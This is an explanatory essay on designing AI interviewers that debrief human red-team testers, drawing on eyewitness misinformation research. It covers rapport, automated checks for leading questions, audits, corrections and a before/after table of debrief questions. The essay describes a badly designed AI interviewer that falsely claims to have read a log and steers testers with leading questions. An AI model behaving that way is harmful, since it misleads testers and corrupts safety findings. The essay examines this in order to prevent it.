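Friendly conversation can help people remember and describe more, as it did for children who got a model's rapport-building questions. It may also make people more willing to accept what the interviewer says.

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people make small talk with a chatbot called Drew, which told them about its favourite food and asked about theirs. Drew then made a false claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a webpage or a second chatbot posing as an expert corrected it. People who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more, but only when Drew made the correction.

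Drew's second statement was true, so its influence did some good. An interviewer with the same influence could do harm by suggesting something false. The experiment didn't test this, and the correlation was modest (0.38), but one participant said Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant".

Building rapport therefore seems safest before the main questions, on subjects unrelated to the test. The interviewer can ask a tester how they got into this work, then keep its tone polite and plain once the account begins. It shouldn't become warmer when the tester reports a fault.

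### Fixed wording, automatic checks and audits

A developer can have an AI interviewer ask everyone exactly the same question, or randomly vary the wording to measure how much it matters. The platform from Gårdhus and colleagues can assign people to different versions automatically. If testers asked "How serious was the leak?" give higher ratings than similar testers asked a neutral question, the difference is an estimate of the distortion.

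This takes many testers. If severity ratings on a four-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8, the developer would need about 160 testers for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a quarter of a point.

Software can also check each question before the person sees it. One check would flag any noun the person hasn't used, such as "leak" when a tester has mentioned only an address. It would miss "Why did the chatbot reveal the address?" if the tester had used all those words but had never said the chatbot was at fault. A second model could look for such presuppositions, but developers should test how many it misses.

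Overall agreement with a human isn't enough to show that an AI can catch interviewing mistakes. In the study by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o and an analyst checked 30 questions for such mistakes. GPT-4o flagged jargon in one question and the analyst flagged it in seven. They agreed on 80% of the questions, but a checker that never flagged anything would have agreed with the analyst on 77%. A check for leading questions would have the same problem if leading questions are rare.

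Suppose that one in 20 follow-ups is leading and each interview has 20 follow-ups. A checker that catches 80% of leading questions would still miss about one every five interviews. Developers can also run a slower check on every finished transcript, which few police forces could afford to do by hand. People can then review a random sample to estimate how many leading questions both checks missed.

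Auditors need a record of the conversation, which model asked the questions, what instructions it had, what else was on the screen and in what order any options appeared. Developers should also keep each question with its answer when they turn interviews into training data. Otherwise nobody can later remove the answers that came from a bad question.

### Warnings and corrections after exposure

An audit will sometimes find that an interviewer has already misled someone. Warning people afterwards usually helps, but Higham et al. (2017) note that results varied widely among the 25 studies combined in Blank and Launay's *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*.

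Vague warnings seem to be less effective. Smołka and Rubínová showed people four similar films of surveillance missions, followed by another person's partly false account of the first mission. Some people then read a warning that reports of events can include mistakes. The warning made no significant difference when people described the mission or answered questions in their own words. When they had to choose from a list, it reduced their acceptance of false details that appeared in none of the films from about 25% to 16%, but didn't help with details that came from one of the other missions.

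That result is discouraging for red-teaming, because a tester may run dozens of similar attacks in a day. If the interviewer attributes an output from the third attack to the first, the tester did see that output, and a general warning may not help them work out which attack produced it.

Better instructions may help more. *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (Spearing, Mah and colleagues, 2024) tested instructions that police could use without knowing which information was false. In two experiments with 422 people, the instructions reduced the misinformation effect and made confidence a better guide to accuracy. In *Protecting against misinformation*, an extended warning eliminated the influence of another witness's account. Warnings given before the false information also reduce errors, even when people testify repeatedly, according to Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses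 of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020).

Developers have an advantage over the police here, because the transcript shows exactly what the AI interviewer added. The AI can say, "I called this a leak, but you hadn't described it that way." It should do so before basing more questions on the mistake. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase suggestibility* reports that repeating false information makes people more likely to accept it, but that hearing it from several sources makes no further difference.

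It's less clear who should make the correction. In the experiment with Drew, belief in the false claim fell by about the same amount whoever corrected it, but people trusted Drew more if it had corrected itself (5.6 out of 7, against 4.8 in the other two groups). Sen and Lee recommend self-correction for this reason. A company that sells a companion chatbot would want that trust, but it might be better for people to trust an interviewer a little less after it has misled them. Every group received a correction and none was tested again later, so the experiment can't show how much of the change was due to the corrections or how long it lasted.

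Some studies have found that warnings can also make people reject correct details because an untrusted source mentioned them too. Smołka and Rubínová found only partial evidence of this. Still, a developer should keep the answers from both before and after a correction, and not assume the later ones are better.

### What the safeguards cost

In the corpse experiment, the early account took about 18 minutes to speak and 30 minutes to type, with no significant difference in the number of correct details. Speaking instead of typing would save 200 testers about 40 hours in total, though someone would have to check the transcripts. Tired or underpaid testers may skip details in either format, and those who give up may differ from those who finish.

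An early account also leaves gaps. A week later, about a fifth of what the students recalled was correct information they hadn't given the first time. Developers who want good coverage therefore need a second conversation, which takes more time and gives the interviewer another chance to suggest something.

Honest "don't know" answers leave gaps in the data, and a team with a release date may be tempted to fill them by making testers choose an answer. A team that does this should at least record which answers were forced guesses. It would be better to spend the money investigating a few of the unknown cases properly.

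### A debrief before and after

Suppose an AI now interviews the tester who saw a chatbot print a name and a street address. The first column shows what a badly designed interviewer might say, and the second shows a better version.

| Contaminated version | Rewritten version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "I've been through your session, and it looks like you found a data leak." | "I haven't seen the log. Please tell me everything you tried and everything the chatbot did, even if it seems minor. If you don't know something, just say so." | The tester gives an account before anyone suggests a finding, and the claim about the log is true |
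| "Whose personal data did it leak?" | "You mentioned an address. Tell me more about that." | The new prompt adds nothing to the tester's own words |
| "Great catch. Other testers found the same thing." | "Thank you." | Praise and other people's answers could make the tester surer without new evidence |
| "So your attack worked?" | "What were you trying to get the chatbot to do, and what did it do?" | "Worked" could mean that the chatbot obeyed or that it did something harmful |
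| "Would you call the leak moderate or high?" | "Using the definitions on the screen, is this low, moderate or high, or can't you tell yet? How sure are you?" | The old question rules out "low" and leaves no room for doubt |
| "To confirm, you found a moderate leak of a customer's address. Is that right?" | "Here is what you said. Please correct anything that's wrong and add anything that's missing." | The tester edits their own words and doesn't have to contradict a summary |

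In the contaminated version, the tester might object to the word "leak" at the start, but each later question makes objecting more awkward. By the end, the address is described as a customer's, although the tester never said so. If the tester agrees with the final summary, that guess becomes a finding.

In the rewritten version, the tester might report that the chatbot printed a name and address when asked for a sample invoice. The tester might add that they don't know whether the person exists and can't rate the severity yet. The software saves this account before the interviewer can access the log.

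In the second stage, the interviewer says it now has the log, shows the tester an output they haven't mentioned, and asks, "Do you remember this, and what do you make of it?" This is still a prompt and may suggest that the output matters. To reduce that risk, the interviewer could also show a few ordinary outputs and ask the same question about each. The developer should record anything added at this stage separately from the tester's first account.

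The company now has to find out whether anyone lives at the address. That takes longer than accepting "moderate", but it addresses a question the tester could not have answered from the chat.
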